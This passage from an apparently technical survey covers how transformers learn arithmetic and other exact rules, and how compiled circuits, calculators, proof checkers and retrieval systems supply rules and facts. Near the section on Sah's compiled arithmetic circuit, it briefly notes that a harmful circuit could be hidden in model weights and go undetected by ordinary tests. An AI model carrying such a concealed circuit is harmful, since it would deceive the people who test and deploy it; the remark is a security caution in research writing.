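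Even a model with beliefs of its own might not have learned how to revise them. Pretraining teaches it to predict a fixed collection of text, which doesn't require it to take in a new fact and work out what else must change. A few more steps of the same training on one sentence may therefore not lead it to revise its beliefs. However, models sometimes learn more from sources that have proved reliable, which is some evidence against this view.

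Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which they could calculate the right response to every edit. They generated sentences in which some properties made others more likely, so that a person who had studied at a school of architecture was probably, but not certainly, an architect. They trained a language model from scratch on these sentences and edited it. They then used Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, to calculate the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would assign to related statements after each edit. The edited model's probabilities consistently differed from the ideal ones. Uncertainty about what counts as a correct edit can't explain this failure, because the researchers knew what the model should have concluded.

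## Training a network to learn an exact rule

Most of the edits in the last section left the old fact in place. Another approach is to train a network until it learns the right procedure. But training only measures how well a network fits its examples, and shortcuts often fit them too. A penalty on large weights favoured the general procedure over a shortcut in the network that adds modulo 113, and large vocabularies did the same in Li and Webb's small transformers. But we can't predict from either condition which rules a transformer can learn from examples.

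Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, tested a case where two rules fit the training data equally well. The input was 20 bits, and the right answer was 1 only if every bit was 1. In training, the last five bits were always 1, so a network could answer correctly by checking all 20 bits or just the first 15. On test inputs with a 0 among the last five bits, the transformer got every answer right.

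An earlier theory holds that networks learn the simplest polynomial that fits the data. It predicts that the transformer would ignore the last five bits, because they never varied. But attention can detect a 0 anywhere in the input as easily as in part of it, and ignoring five positions would add complexity. Predicting what a transformer will learn therefore requires a measure of simplicity designed for transformers.

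### RASP and the RASP-L conjecture

Gail Weiss and colleagues introduced the programming language RASP in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021). A RASP program takes a sequence and returns another of the same length. *Tracr* (2023) explains how the parts of a RASP program correspond roughly to those of a transformer. The sequences the program stores are like the residual stream. Operations on one position at a time are like MLP layers, and operations that select other positions and combine their values are like attention. RASP has no loops, because a transformer's forward pass has a fixed number of layers.

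For example, a short program can find the most frequent letter in "abbcb". At each position, it selects the positions so far that hold the same letter and counts them, which gives 1, 1, 2, 1, 3. It then finds the position with the highest count and returns the letter there, b. The program works for a sequence of any length.

Zhou and colleagues defined a stricter version of RASP, called RASP-L, to exclude programs that a transformer could represent but would struggle to learn. Values must be small whole numbers. A program can compare two positions or move to the next one, but it can't do other arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the input. A network that learned to find the middle of a 20-token input would probably not have learned a method that works for 50 tokens.

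Their conjecture says that a transformer trained to near-perfect accuracy on its training data is likely to handle longer inputs if three conditions hold:

- Realisability: one transformer, with the same weights, can solve the task at every length.
- Simplicity: a short RASP-L program solves the task.
- Diversity: the training data is varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on that data.

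One hypothesis is that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits their training data. Quus requires everything that plus requires and also an exception, so a network should not learn quus from data that doesn't include the exception. It might still learn a shortcut that is shorter than both.

The researchers tested transformers on seven tasks. Short programs exist for four of them: counting, finding the most frequent token, sorting, and copying a sequence without repeated tokens. On all four, transformers handled inputs longer than those in training. A model trained to write out counts of up to 50 numbers was almost perfect on counts of 100. The researchers could not write simple programs for the other three tasks, which were ordinary addition, copying sequences with repeated tokens, and parity (whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones). Transformers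 failed on longer inputs in all three, and in addition and parity they did no better than chance on inputs five or more tokens longer than in training.

### Addition forwards and backwards

Ordinary addition is hard to write in RASP-L for two reasons. The program must pair up the corresponding digits of the two numbers, which normally requires arithmetic on positions, and it must work out all the carries before it writes the first digit.

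Zhou and colleagues solved the first problem by putting a letter before each digit to mark its column. They wrote 54 + 37 as "a5b4 + a3b7", so that attention could match digits by their letters. To solve the second problem, they wrote the answer, 91, in reverse as "b1a9".

Writing the units first makes carrying easy because the model can work out the carry from the digit it just wrote. If a column contains the digits a and b and the model wrote d below them, there is a carry exactly when d is less than a + b. In 478 + 356, the model first writes 4 below 8 and 6. Since 4 is less than 14, it carries 1 and writes 3 in the tens column. Since 3 is less than 7 + 5, it carries 1 again and writes 8 in the hundreds column. Each step needs only the current column, the previous column and the last digit written.

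With column letters, models trained on shorter sums could add random 50-digit numbers whether they wrote the answer forwards or in reverse. But random sums rarely have long chains of carries like the one in 499 + 501. On 50-digit sums with the longest possible chains, most models that wrote in reverse made no errors if they had trained on numbers of more than 40 digits. The models that wrote forwards failed, probably because they had learned a shortcut that used only the next few columns.

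The conjecture suggests fixing this by training on data where the shortcut fails. Zhou and colleagues chose the length of the carry chain at random, then generated a sum to match, so that long chains became common. Models that wrote the answer forwards then succeeded on the hard sums too. A RASP-L program for forward addition with column letters exists, but it is much longer than the one for reverse addition.

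### What the theory can predict

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their conjecture can't predict how far a model will generalise. Finding the shortest program for a task is probably intractable, so nobody can say in advance exactly how varied the training data must be. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) questions the idea behind the conjecture, because a large transformer starts from random weights that mix many computations together, and training won't necessarily find a short program easily even if one exists.

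More recent theory mostly uses C-RASP, a related language based on counting. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) tested it on a range of regular languages, patterns that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise. Transformers handled much longer inputs when the pattern could be written in C-RASP, but their accuracy fell sharply when it could not.

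Tasks in C-RASP also have a mathematical guarantee, but *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers* (2026) explains that it assumes an idealised form of learning. The guarantee concerns a series of transformers that are trained on longer and longer inputs and eventually settle on one algorithm. In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved that no general method can calculate how long those inputs have to be. So even when the theory predicts that a transformer will eventually learn a rule, we may not be able to determine whether a particular training run used long enough inputs. Even so, *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls the C-RASP framework the most predictive account known.

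### Changes that help with longer inputs

In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) built the column labels into the network. Hu and colleagues, who ran the gap experiments described earlier, trained models to quote a written program as they followed it. The table compares their results with those of Zhou and colleagues.

| Method | Longest inputs in training | Tested on | Right answers (per cent) |
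|---|---|---|---|
| Parity with written steps (Zhou and colleagues) | 40 bits | 50 bits | 100 |
| Reversed addition with column letters (Zhou and colleagues) | over 40 digits | 50 digits, longest carries | 100 in most runs |
| Addition with built-in column labels (McLeish and colleagues) | 20 digits | 100 digits | up to 99 |
| Addition with a quoted program, Llama 2 7B (Hu and colleagues) | 5 digits | 9 digits | 91.1 |
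| Addition with a quoted program, GPT-3.5 (Hu and colleagues) | 5 digits | 12 digits | over 95 |

Written steps help only if each one is easy to compute in a single forward pass. For parity, Zhou and colleagues had the model go through the ones in the input and write "+" or "−" after each to record whether the count so far was even or odd. When they had it write the last digit of the total count instead, the model did not generalise significantly to longer inputs. Written steps made the model worse at finding the most frequent token, because those steps were harder to produce than the answer itself.

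McLeish and colleagues write numbers with the units digit first and add a learned vector to each digit to mark its place. All the units digits get the same vector, all the tens digits get another, and so on. The training numbers have at most 20 digits, so the researchers train the vectors for later places by starting the numbering at a random point from 1 to 100. A 20-digit number might use vectors 71 to 90, for example. Training covers vectors up to about number 120, and the models could add numbers of up to 120 digits.

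A standard transformer with these labels reached 92.9 per cent accuracy on sums longer than those in training. Running the same layers more than once and feeding the original input back in raised accuracy to 99.1 per cent. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) also repeats layers, but varies the number of repetitions with the length of the problem. This suits tasks such as addition and parity, where one short program has to run many times.

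McLeish and colleagues' success on addition is good evidence that lining up the digits was a large part of the difficulty. That difficulty also explains why column labels helped Barman and colleagues' models. But the labels didn't make the networks good at other procedures. The best model trained to sort up to 10 numbers of up to 10 digits sorted only 4.5 per cent of lists correctly when tested on up to 30 numbers of up to 30 digits. McLeish and colleagues trained only on arithmetic and sorting, so they did not show that the method works in a general language model.

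In Hu and colleagues' rule-following fine-tuning, the prompt contains a short Python program for column addition. At each step, the model copies the line it is about to apply, applies it, and writes the new values of the digits, the carry and the answer so far. In ordinary training on written steps, the model must infer from a line such as "7+6+0=3" that the 0 is the carry. Llama 2 7B trained that way got less than 40 per cent of nine-digit sums right.

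GPT-3.5 needed 100 examples to learn to follow the program, while Llama 2 7B needed at least 150,000. Hu and colleagues suggest that following rules is a general skill that stronger models have already gained in pretraining. But GPT-3.5 could already get 46.2 per cent of 15-digit sums right when it answered directly, so its result is weaker evidence of generalisation from five digits to twelve than it appears in the table. Researchers could test whether these models use the program by changing one line, for example to carry at 9 instead of 10, and checking whether the answers change to match.

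Learning a procedure may also lead a model to stop using it. In *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026) trained a model with 86 million weights on written steps from GASING, an Indonesian method that teaches calculation from left to right. The model answered over 80 per cent of new problems correctly. It first learned to follow the steps and later began to recall intermediate results without working them out. The network that added modulo 113 developed in the opposite order, memorising its examples before finding a general method.

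### Why multiplication is harder

In addition, each column contains one pair of digits. In multiplication, every digit of one number has to be multiplied by every digit of the other. Number the digits from 0 on the right, and write a and b for the digits of the two numbers. The total for column k is

tₖ = Σ aᵢbⱼ (over all i + j = k) + rₖ₋₁

where rₖ₋₁ is the carry from the previous column. The digit written is tₖ mod 10, and the next carry is tₖ divided by 10, rounded down. For 12 × 34, the totals are:

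- Units: 2 × 4 = 8. Write 8 and carry 0.
- Tens: 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10. Write 0 and carry 1.
- Hundreds: 1 × 3 + 1 = 4. Write 4.

The answer is 408. When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, the thousands digit of the answer depends on ten products of single digits, four in its own column and six that affect the carry.

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on 80,800 of these four-digit problems, writing every number with its units digit first. Ordinary training used only the problems and their answers. In a second method, called implicit chain of thought, the examples at first also included the written working. After each pass through the data, the researchers removed eight more tokens from the start of the working, until the model had to answer directly.

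| Training method | Layers | Products fully right (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | about 1 or less |
| Ordinary | 12 | about 1 |
| Working gradually removed | 2 | 100 |
| Extra training on column totals | 2 | 99 |

The ordinary model got about 81 per cent of individual digits right. It learned the two digits on the right and the one on the far left first, then the hundreds digit, but never the four in between. Changing an early digit of the input had too little effect on the model's scores for the middle digits of the answer. Bai and colleagues conclude that training had reached a partial solution that no small change to the weights could improve.

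In the first of the successful model's two layers, each attention head attends to one digit from each number and stores information about the pair at the current token position. When the model is about to write a digit of the answer, heads in the second layer attend to the positions that hold the pairs needed for that digit. For the hundreds digit, these include a₂b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂, as well as the pairs that determine the carry. A probe could estimate the column total tₖ much more accurately from this model's vectors than from the ordinary model's.

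The model represents digits with waves similar to those in pretrained models. In a three-dimensional plot of its final vectors, the even digits form one pentagon and the odd digits form another, parallel to it.

Much of this account rests on attention patterns and probes, which don't prove that the model needs each connection. Bai and colleagues also ran a different kind of test, shown in the last row of the table. They trained a two-layer model without any written working, but added a penalty whenever two of its attention heads failed to predict tₖ, and the model learned to multiply. This supports their view that ordinary training fails because the model doesn't find the column totals, although the penalty also gives the model part of the procedure.

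The result does not show that transformers in general cannot learn multiplication from answers. Bai and colleagues cite an earlier model with two billion weights that reached 95 per cent after ordinary training, and GPT-5.5, as we saw, gets nearly all four-digit products right without written steps. Their successful models worked on numbers of one fixed length, so we don't know whether the method those models learned would work on longer numbers.

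### A different layout for multiplication

Bai and colleagues attribute the failure to long-range dependencies, meaning that each digit of the answer depends on input digits far away in the text. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that these dependencies come from writing the problem in a single line, not from multiplication itself. In long multiplication on paper, every step involves only neighbouring digits.

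Wei puts two binary numbers on a grid in which each cell holds the product of one digit from each number. At every step, the products move diagonally towards the first column, which adds them up and passes carries to the next cell. For 3 × 3, or 11 × 11 in binary, the column totals before carrying are 1, 2 and 1. Carrying turns them into 1001, which is 9. Each cell only needs information from its immediate neighbours.

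A network with 321 weights learned this step from numbers of two to six bits. When it was applied repeatedly to the whole grid, it multiplied every tested pair correctly, including numbers of 4,096 bits. The system rounds every cell to a whole number after each step, so small errors can't build up.

However, Wei's network had to learn only one local step, much like the column step in addition, because the designer built in the repetition. The grid already contains all the products of individual digits, and training showed the network the correct result of each step. The experiments cover only binary numbers, and decimal carrying would involve more cases.

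Transformers given the same grid and training also learned the single step perfectly, but failed on longer numbers when they had to repeat it, so the layout alone is not enough. Wei accepts this and argues that a layout and an architecture must suit each other.

The two papers' claims about transformers conflict less than their titles suggest. According to both, a transformer that reads the problem as a line of digits must combine information from distant positions. Wei shows that another system can replace these long connections with many local steps, but the number of steps grows with the length of the numbers. For 4,096 bits, that system took 4,106 steps, far more than the number of layers in a transformer's forward pass. A language model could do something similar only by writing out its intermediate results.

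### Practice at combining parts

In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni replied to Fodor and Pylyshyn's systematicity argument with a training method called meta-learning for compositionality. It trains a standard transformer on a long series of small invented languages. The network sees a few examples from each language and then has to interpret new combinations of that language's words. Memorising the meanings doesn't help because they change from one language to the next.

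In one test language, "dax" meant a red circle, "dax fep" meant three red circles, and "zup" meant a yellow circle. From these examples, the learner had to work out that "zup fep" meant three yellow circles. Across such tasks, about 81 per cent of the answers from 25 people followed the rules, compared with about 82 per cent of the network's. The scores were close partly because Lake and Baroni had included human-like mistakes in the network's training. On a standard test that translates commands into actions, a network trained this way made errors on less than 1 per cent of new combinations of familiar words.

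This is a good reply to the claim that a network can be systematic only if a designer builds symbols into it. But the network always failed when the test required longer outputs or more complex sentence structures than it had seen in training. It had learned to put new words into familiar patterns, which is only part of what a general rule requires. Fodor and Pylyshyn could also reply that the training explains the systematicity, since training on different languages could have taught the network something else.

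### Training on checkable answers

Reasoning models, which did much better than others on Sinha and colleagues' running totals, usually get part of their training from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several solutions to each problem. In the simplest version, a right final answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and the training compares each solution with the average for that problem:

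advantage = reward − average reward

If two of eight solutions are right, the average reward is 0.25, so the right ones have an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. Training makes the tokens in solutions with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens in the other solutions less likely. Because the reward doesn't show which steps led to the right answer, training also reinforces mistakes that happened not to matter. For example, Qwen3-32B's correct answer to 55900 + 40560 would have earned the full reward even though it did not follow from the written steps.

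A shortcut can also score nearly as well as the real procedure. Some models seem to look only one column ahead for each carry. A model that did this, and assumed no carry when the digits in that column added up to 9, would get about 91 per cent of random three-digit sums right. If it made enough slips when working out every carry to get only 80 per cent right, the shortcut would score higher on average, and training would tend to move the model away from the correct procedure.

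One remedy is to check the steps as well as the answer. Bai and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Jonathan Uesato and others, in which feedback on every step led to fewer reasoning errors on school mathematics problems than feedback on answers alone. Checking steps requires a reliable way to judge each one, which is easy for column addition but harder for most reasoning. Another remedy is to choose problems on which the shortcut fails, as Zhou and colleagues did with long carries. A model that looks only one column ahead would get sums like 149 + 256 wrong and would receive no reward.

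## Compiled circuits, calculators and external fact stores

Training can teach a network a shortcut instead of the real procedure, so some researchers supply the procedure themselves. They calculate weights that carry it out, or connect the model to a calculator, a proof checker or a collection of documents. The methods differ in where the rule or fact is stored, what triggers its use and which errors remain.

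| Method | Where the rule or fact is | What triggers it | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled circuit | Calculated weights | A fixed pattern in the input, or a program that someone supplies | Inputs outside its range, rounding, text that the model adds afterwards |
| Calculator or code | A separate program | The model's decision to call it | Missing calls, wrong arguments, miscopied results |
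| Built-in calculator | A module inside the network | A learned switch | Wrong operation or wrong numbers |
| Exact checker | A separate program | The surrounding software | Checking the wrong statement, finding no proof |
| Retrieval | Documents | A search, which the model may have to request | Wrong passage, misreading, conflict with the weights |
| Lookup memory | A trained table | Matching keys and, in some designs, a learned gate | The same as for other learned facts |

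### Programs turned into weights

A compiler translates a program into a form that a machine can run. Tracr takes a program in RASP, the language described in the last section, and calculates the weights of a transformer that runs it. ALTA is a later compiler that also handles loops. The compiled networks follow their programs exactly but contain no knowledge of language. Researchers use Tracr mainly to test interpretability methods on networks whose mechanism they already know.

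A Tracr network runs a single program, but Giannou and colleagues showed in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023) how to calculate weights that can run any program. The input contains both the instructions and the memory, and each output becomes the next input. The network needs only one instruction, which subtracts one number from another and jumps to a chosen place in the program if the result is zero or less. To add 68 and 57, a program first subtracts 57 from a memory cell containing 0, which leaves −57. It then subtracts −57 from a cell containing 68, which leaves 125.

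*Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) extended this design to 22 instructions and reduced it from ten layers to eight. Each forward pass carries out one instruction. The layers fetch the instruction, read its numbers, subtract, write the result to memory and work out which instruction comes next. All 22 instructions share one subtraction layer, so Loom adds a number by subtracting its negative. The last layer moves the stored values back to exactly −1 or 1, which stops small errors from building up. Programmers can write for Loom in a subset of C, and it has run a Sudoku solver and a game of Snake.

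Loom is a clear case of a transformer that consults a rule. The program is stored in memory, separately from the weights that read it. Replacing an "add" instruction with a "subtract" instruction makes the same weights subtract.

Turkcan checked the subtraction layer on all 65,536 pairs of eight-bit numbers, and Loom passed 111 tests of its instructions and of complete programs. Loom's "add" instruction is correct only when the result fits in a signed eight-bit number, which ranges from −128 to 127, so it gives 125 for 68 + 57 but −128 for 68 + 60. Handling larger numbers requires a program that splits them into parts. Another instruction searches memory for a value, and its result is meaningless if the value occurs twice.

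The company Percepta announced a similar machine in March 2026. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes it as a seven-layer transformer whose weights contain an interpreter for WebAssembly, a simple instruction language into which compilers can translate C. The network receives a program as tokens. A program to add 3 and 5 has four instructions: store 3, store 5, add, and output the result. The network then writes out each step until it reaches 8 and halts.

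A transformer can't change text it has already written, so the network must find the current value of a memory cell somewhere in its earlier output. It gives the entry for address j the key (2j, −j²) and searches for address i with the query (i, 1). Multiplying the two gives the score

2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²

which is highest when j = i. In a search for address 3, for example, addresses 1 to 5 score 5, 8, 9, 8 and 5. Because each key is a point in a plane, software can find the best match without checking every key, and the time per step grows only with the logarithm of the length of the text. Tzamos reports more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor and correct solutions to very hard Sudokus.

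This has some independent support. To check Percepta's claim, oaustegard wrote *llm-as-computer*, code for a transformer that runs programs with the same kind of lookup. *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?*, on austegard.com, describes the check and accepts the main claim. Rebuilding the mechanism shows that the design works, but it doesn't test Percepta's own network. That network's vectors have only 36 entries, and it is not a chatbot that has learned to compute. Tzamos presents pairing such a machine with a general model as a possible next step.

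### Arithmetic inside existing language models

Putting a whole computer inside a language model is possible but slow. *LM²* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026) describes QwenPU, an earlier project that added a processor to Qwen3.5-4B and used it to run a tiny story-writing model as a program. Each character of the story took about 25,000 tokens. Chawla and Dhiman trained another small story model and compiled its calculations directly into added layers of a host model, so that each character took only one token. But their story model predicted text less well because they had to restrict its arithmetic to make it compile.

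In *A CPU Inside an LLM*, an unreviewed preprint from November 2026, Sah, a single independent researcher, compiled a circuit for arithmetic into two existing models, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B. Sah lengthened the vectors in the residual stream, from 2,560 entries to 3,700 in Granite, and reserved the new entries for the circuit. The circuit reads the digits, calculates the result and raises the scores of the tokens that spell it. Its non-zero weights make up less than 0.06 per cent of either model's weights, and none come from training.

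These models rescale the whole vector before each attention and MLP layer, by a factor that varies more than 250-fold, so an entry that should be 7 might arrive as 0.1 or as 20. To correct for this, Sah added a reference entry that should always be 1. Rescaling multiplies both entries by the same factor, so the circuit can recover the 7 by dividing the first entry by the reference entry.

The table shows the results on 1,200 additions, subtractions and multiplications of numbers with up to six digits. The figures are percentages.

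| Model | Right answers before | Circuit's own digits right | First number printed right | Right with no decimals added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.2 3B | 15.7 | 99.2 | 97.1 | 90.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 47.3 | 100 | 99.5 | 99.5 |

The printed answers are worse than the circuit's own digits because the language model takes over again when the circuit has finished. Given "10+ -8=", Qwen's circuit produced the correct answer, 2, and the model then added a 0 to make 20. Sah traced seven Qwen errors, and all were of this kind. Most of the errors traced in an earlier version of the Granite circuit came from rounding. For example, it gave −9,082 for −348 × 29, but the correct −10,092 when it ran at higher numerical precision. Both models added extra digits less often when the calculation was part of a sentence, probably because the next token is then more likely to be a word or a full stop.

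Sah also compared the circuit with fine-tuning, on a separate set of problems. Training on 12,800 examples raised Granite's accuracy from 24.7 to 42.2 per cent but lowered Qwen's from 73.7 to 61.7. With the circuit, Granite scored 96.7 per cent and Qwen 99.7. Fine-tuning was a weak baseline here, since it made Qwen worse. Barman and colleagues trained a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, on 50,000 examples, and it correctly answered 94 per cent of sums of familiar lengths, although it only had to learn addition.

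The circuit works only on a narrow range of problems. It handles whole numbers of up to six digits, and it multiplies two numbers only if they have at most seven digits in total. It responds to expressions such as "68 + 57 =" but not to those with a decimal point, a comma, brackets, a dollar sign or a second operation. For those, the model has to use its ordinary arithmetic. But the circuit never activated by mistake on 10,400 test inputs outside its range. Sah warns that someone could hide a harmful circuit in a model in the same way, because ordinary tests would be unlikely to trigger it.

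Exact arithmetic raised each model's score on 1,319 school mathematics word problems by only about one percentage point. An earlier version of the circuit reduced Granite's correct answers on 60 of these problems from 41 to 22, because it wrote one digit per token when Granite normally writes up to three. The circuit had calculated correctly in 18 of the 19 new failures, but Granite misread the unfamiliar tokens. For example, it copied 1245 as "1.2.4.5" and responded to a correct 1250 with "Wait, that's wrong". The score rose to 42 when the circuit wrote digits in Granite's usual groups.

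### Calling a calculator

Most systems in use leave exact calculation to a separate program. Suppose a user says that a theatre sold 68 tickets on Saturday and 57 on Sunday, and asks for the total. A tool call then works as follows:

1. The prompt tells the model that it can run Python code and how to mark the code.
2. The model writes a marked block containing "print(68+57)".
3. The software around the model pauses it and sends the code to a Python interpreter.
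4. The interpreter returns 125, and the software adds this to the text.
5. The model reads the longer text and writes its answer.

Python's addition is exact, but the model can still fail at steps 2 and 5. It might guess the total instead of calling the tool. It might write "68+75" or "68−57", and Python would correctly evaluate the wrong expression. Or it might miscopy the result, as Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes did in *AI-rithmetic*.

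*Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026), another single-author preprint, measured the first two kinds of failure. The calculator is a sheet on which a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, does column arithmetic one step at a time. The model also decides when to use the sheet during a conversation. With four examples in the prompt, the original model used it for 80.9 per cent of the problems that required it. Further training raised this to 98.9 per cent, and 99.4 per cent of the trained model's calls were appropriate. The trained model wrote the correct calculation for 98.3 per cent of expressions within ordinary text but 92.8 per cent of word problems.

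The training also lowered accuracy on 1,069 school mathematics questions that had played no part in development, from 54.9 per cent to 49.1. The trained model used the sheet on 619 of these questions and got 327 of them right, while the original model got 368 of the same questions right without it. The trained model also did worse on the questions for which it didn't use the sheet. Mohsenvand concludes that the model had become worse at reasoning through several steps, which a calculator can't make up for.

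Some designs build the calculator into the network, so the model doesn't have to write code. In OccamLLM, which Owen Dugan and colleagues published in 2024, the language model's internal vectors control a small module that performs operations such as addition, multiplication and square roots. The module takes its numbers from the text, and a learned switch determines whether the next piece of output comes from the module or the language model. With Llama 3 8B as the language model, OccamLLM got all the single-operation problems right in the researchers' tests. The language model still has to choose the operation and break longer problems into steps. The similar design in *IGC* got 98 to 99 per cent of problems right on a standard arithmetic test. Both designs save the time needed to write code and wait for the result.

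### Checking every case and checking the answer

Sketchpad also addresses the problem raised earlier with plus and quus, that a network might fail on the next sum however many it has got right. Mohsenvand avoids this by restricting the model's input. At each step, the model receives the name of an operation and a picture of three cells, without access to its earlier steps. It outputs a digit, a carry and the next operation. A conventional program moves to the next column and writes the outputs on the sheet.

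There are finitely many such pictures. Addition has 11 × 11 × 2 = 242 cases, because each of two cells contains one of ten digits or is blank, and there may or may not be a carry. All the procedures together, including long division and square roots, have 2,446. If the model gets every case right and the surrounding program is correct, calculations of any length must be right. The model got 12 of the cases right before training and all of them afterward. After training, the correct token's score was always at least 3.02 higher than any other's, so rounding that changes each score by less than 1.51 can't change an answer.

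Mohsenvand also proves that this guarantee is impossible if each step can depend on earlier steps, as in a chain of thought. For any finite set of tests, some model passes them all but fails on a longer problem.

The guarantee matters less in practice than it would have two years ago. On 220 problems, made up of sums of up to 1,000 digits and products of numbers of up to 20 digits, Sketchpad got every answer right. Without tools, GPT-6.1 Sol got 217 right and Claude Opus 5.5 got 216, and all of their errors were on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. The wrong answers looked just like the right ones, though, so a user could only have found them by checking.

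An unreliable model can also propose an answer for an exact program to check. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and axioms. A small core does all the checking, so it doesn't matter how the model found the proof. Lean accepts a proof that 68 + 57 = 125, but nobody can construct a proof that 68 + 57 = 115 that it would accept. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used Lean to check its solutions to three problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad.

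Lean does not check whether a formal statement matches the question someone meant to ask. If a model misreads 57 as 75, it can still give a valid proof that 68 + 75 = 143. People translated the Olympiad problems for AlphaProof by hand, so the model could not introduce this kind of error. Mohsenvand used Lean to prove the theorem about finite checks, but has not proved in Lean that the program around the model carries out long division correctly.

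Simpler checks can let errors through. Sketchpad checks the expansion of an algebraic expression by setting x to 1. The correct expansion of (x + 1)² is x² + 2x + 1, which gives 4. But x² + x + 2 also gives 4, so the check would accept it. Two wrong coefficients can cancel out, although a single one always changes the total. Checking more values of x makes it less likely that an error is missed.

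### Looking facts up

A store of documents can serve a language model for facts as a calculator does for arithmetic. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program converts the question into a vector, finds the passages whose vectors are most similar, and gives them to the model along with the question. The facts stay in the documents, where people can read and correct them.

Patrick Lewis and colleagues, who introduced the method under this name in 2020, tested how easily such a system can be updated. They asked it who held 82 world leadership positions whose holders had changed between 2016 and 2018, using copies of Wikipedia from those two years. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

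| Documents | Leaders in 2016 | Leaders in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Wikipedia | 70 | 4 |
| 2018 Wikipedia | 12 | 68 |

Replacing the documents updated most of the answers without further training. None of the editing methods discussed earlier can replace an encyclopedia's worth of facts this easily. But about 30 per cent of the answers were wrong even with the right documents. The search may return the wrong passage, or the model may misinterpret a relevant one.

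The documents can also contradict what the model has stored in its weights. In the 2024 study ClashEval, Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou gave six models passages in which they had altered the facts. Even when a model could answer correctly without the passage, it adopted the passage's wrong answer more than 60 per cent of the time. This happened less often when the altered value was far from the truth, or when the model's confidence in its original answer was high. A model needs to accept updated facts from documents without repeating their errors, but it often can't determine from a passage whether the world has changed or the author made a mistake.

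Other designs put the store inside the network, such as the memory layers that Vincent-Pierre Berges and colleagues at Meta described in 2024. A memory layer works like the key-value memory in an MLP layer but uses only the few entries whose keys best match the current vector. To search a million keys quickly, it splits the vector in two and compares each half with its own set of 1,000 half-keys. Each full key combines one half-key from each set, so 2,000 comparisons cover all million keys. Models with memory layers outperformed ordinary models that used more than twice as much computation, and improved most on questions about facts.

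Engram, which researchers at DeepSeek and Peking University introduced in January 2026, uses the text itself as the key to a large table of vectors. It converts the last two or three tokens into an address and retrieves the vector stored there. A learned gate uses the context to determine how much of this vector to add to the residual stream. The early layers of an ordinary model have to assemble a name such as Pietro Mennea from its tokens, but Engram can provide part of the result directly.

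A 27-billion-weight model with Engram scored 3.4 points higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 5.0 points higher on a set of reasoning tasks than a model without Engram that had the same size and used as much computation. When the researchers switched off Engram in the trained model, it lost more than half of its score on factual questions but kept most of its reading comprehension. This suggests that much of the model's factual knowledge was stored in Engram's table.

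These tables are easier to locate than facts spread over many MLP layers, but harder to update than documents. Their entries are vectors that only the trained network can use, so nobody can type in a new birthplace. In Engram, different phrases can also share an address, so changing the entry there would affect all of them. A description such as "the discoverer of polonium" leads to different entries from "Marie Curie", so a correction made under her name might not apply to the description.

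### Whether the model or the larger system has the rule

Tzamos argues that tools leave the ability to compute outside the model, just as building aeroplanes didn't give people the ability to fly on their own. A model that calls Python describes a calculation and waits for another system to do it. Without the tool, the model has to add the way it did before. It may also be unable to tell when a faulty tool has returned the wrong answer.

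The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made the best-known case for the other side in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagined Otto, who has a failing memory and keeps the address of a museum in a notebook. In their view, Otto believes the museum is there even before he looks up the address, because the notebook does for him what memory does for other people. It matters that he always carries the notebook, consults it without hesitation and trusts its contents. By this standard, a calculator could be part of a model's knowledge of arithmetic if the model used it whenever it needed to. The original Qwen model would not qualify, because it failed to use the sheet for nearly a fifth of the problems that required it, but the trained one comes much closer.

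Putting a calculator in a model's weights doesn't settle whether the model explicitly represents the rules of arithmetic. Sah's circuit is stored in the same file as Granite, but no weights connect the circuit's entries in the residual stream to Granite's own. Within its range, the circuit meets three of the criteria for explicit representation: we know where it is, it works with any digits, and changing it would change the answers as predicted. It doesn't meet the reuse criterion for the model as a whole, because Granite answers "68 + 57 =" with the circuit and "$68 + $57 =" with its old method, and the two can disagree. A separate calculator that handled every sum would be more consistent than a circuit in the weights that handles only some.

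Whether it matters that an ability belongs to the model itself depends on what someone is using. Someone who uses a chatbot relies on the whole system and needs to know how often its final answers are right. Someone who downloads only the weights needs to know what those can do alone, which includes anything done by a compiled circuit but not by a Python interpreter.

### Knowing when to calculate

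Like the patch for 68 + 57, a calculator takes over from the model on certain inputs. But it contains a procedure instead of a single answer, so it also works for sums nobody has tested. If engineers find a fault in the procedure, fixing it corrects every calculation it affected.

But neither a patch nor a calculator helps with a question that doesn't trigger it. The fixed trigger in Sah's circuit never activated falsely in the tests, but it misses sums stated in words. A learned trigger covers far more questions and makes some mistakes. Chawla and Dhiman also rely on the host model for triggering, although their story generator is compiled. Their software prompts the host to classify whether a message requests a story, then compares the host's scores for "yes" and "no".

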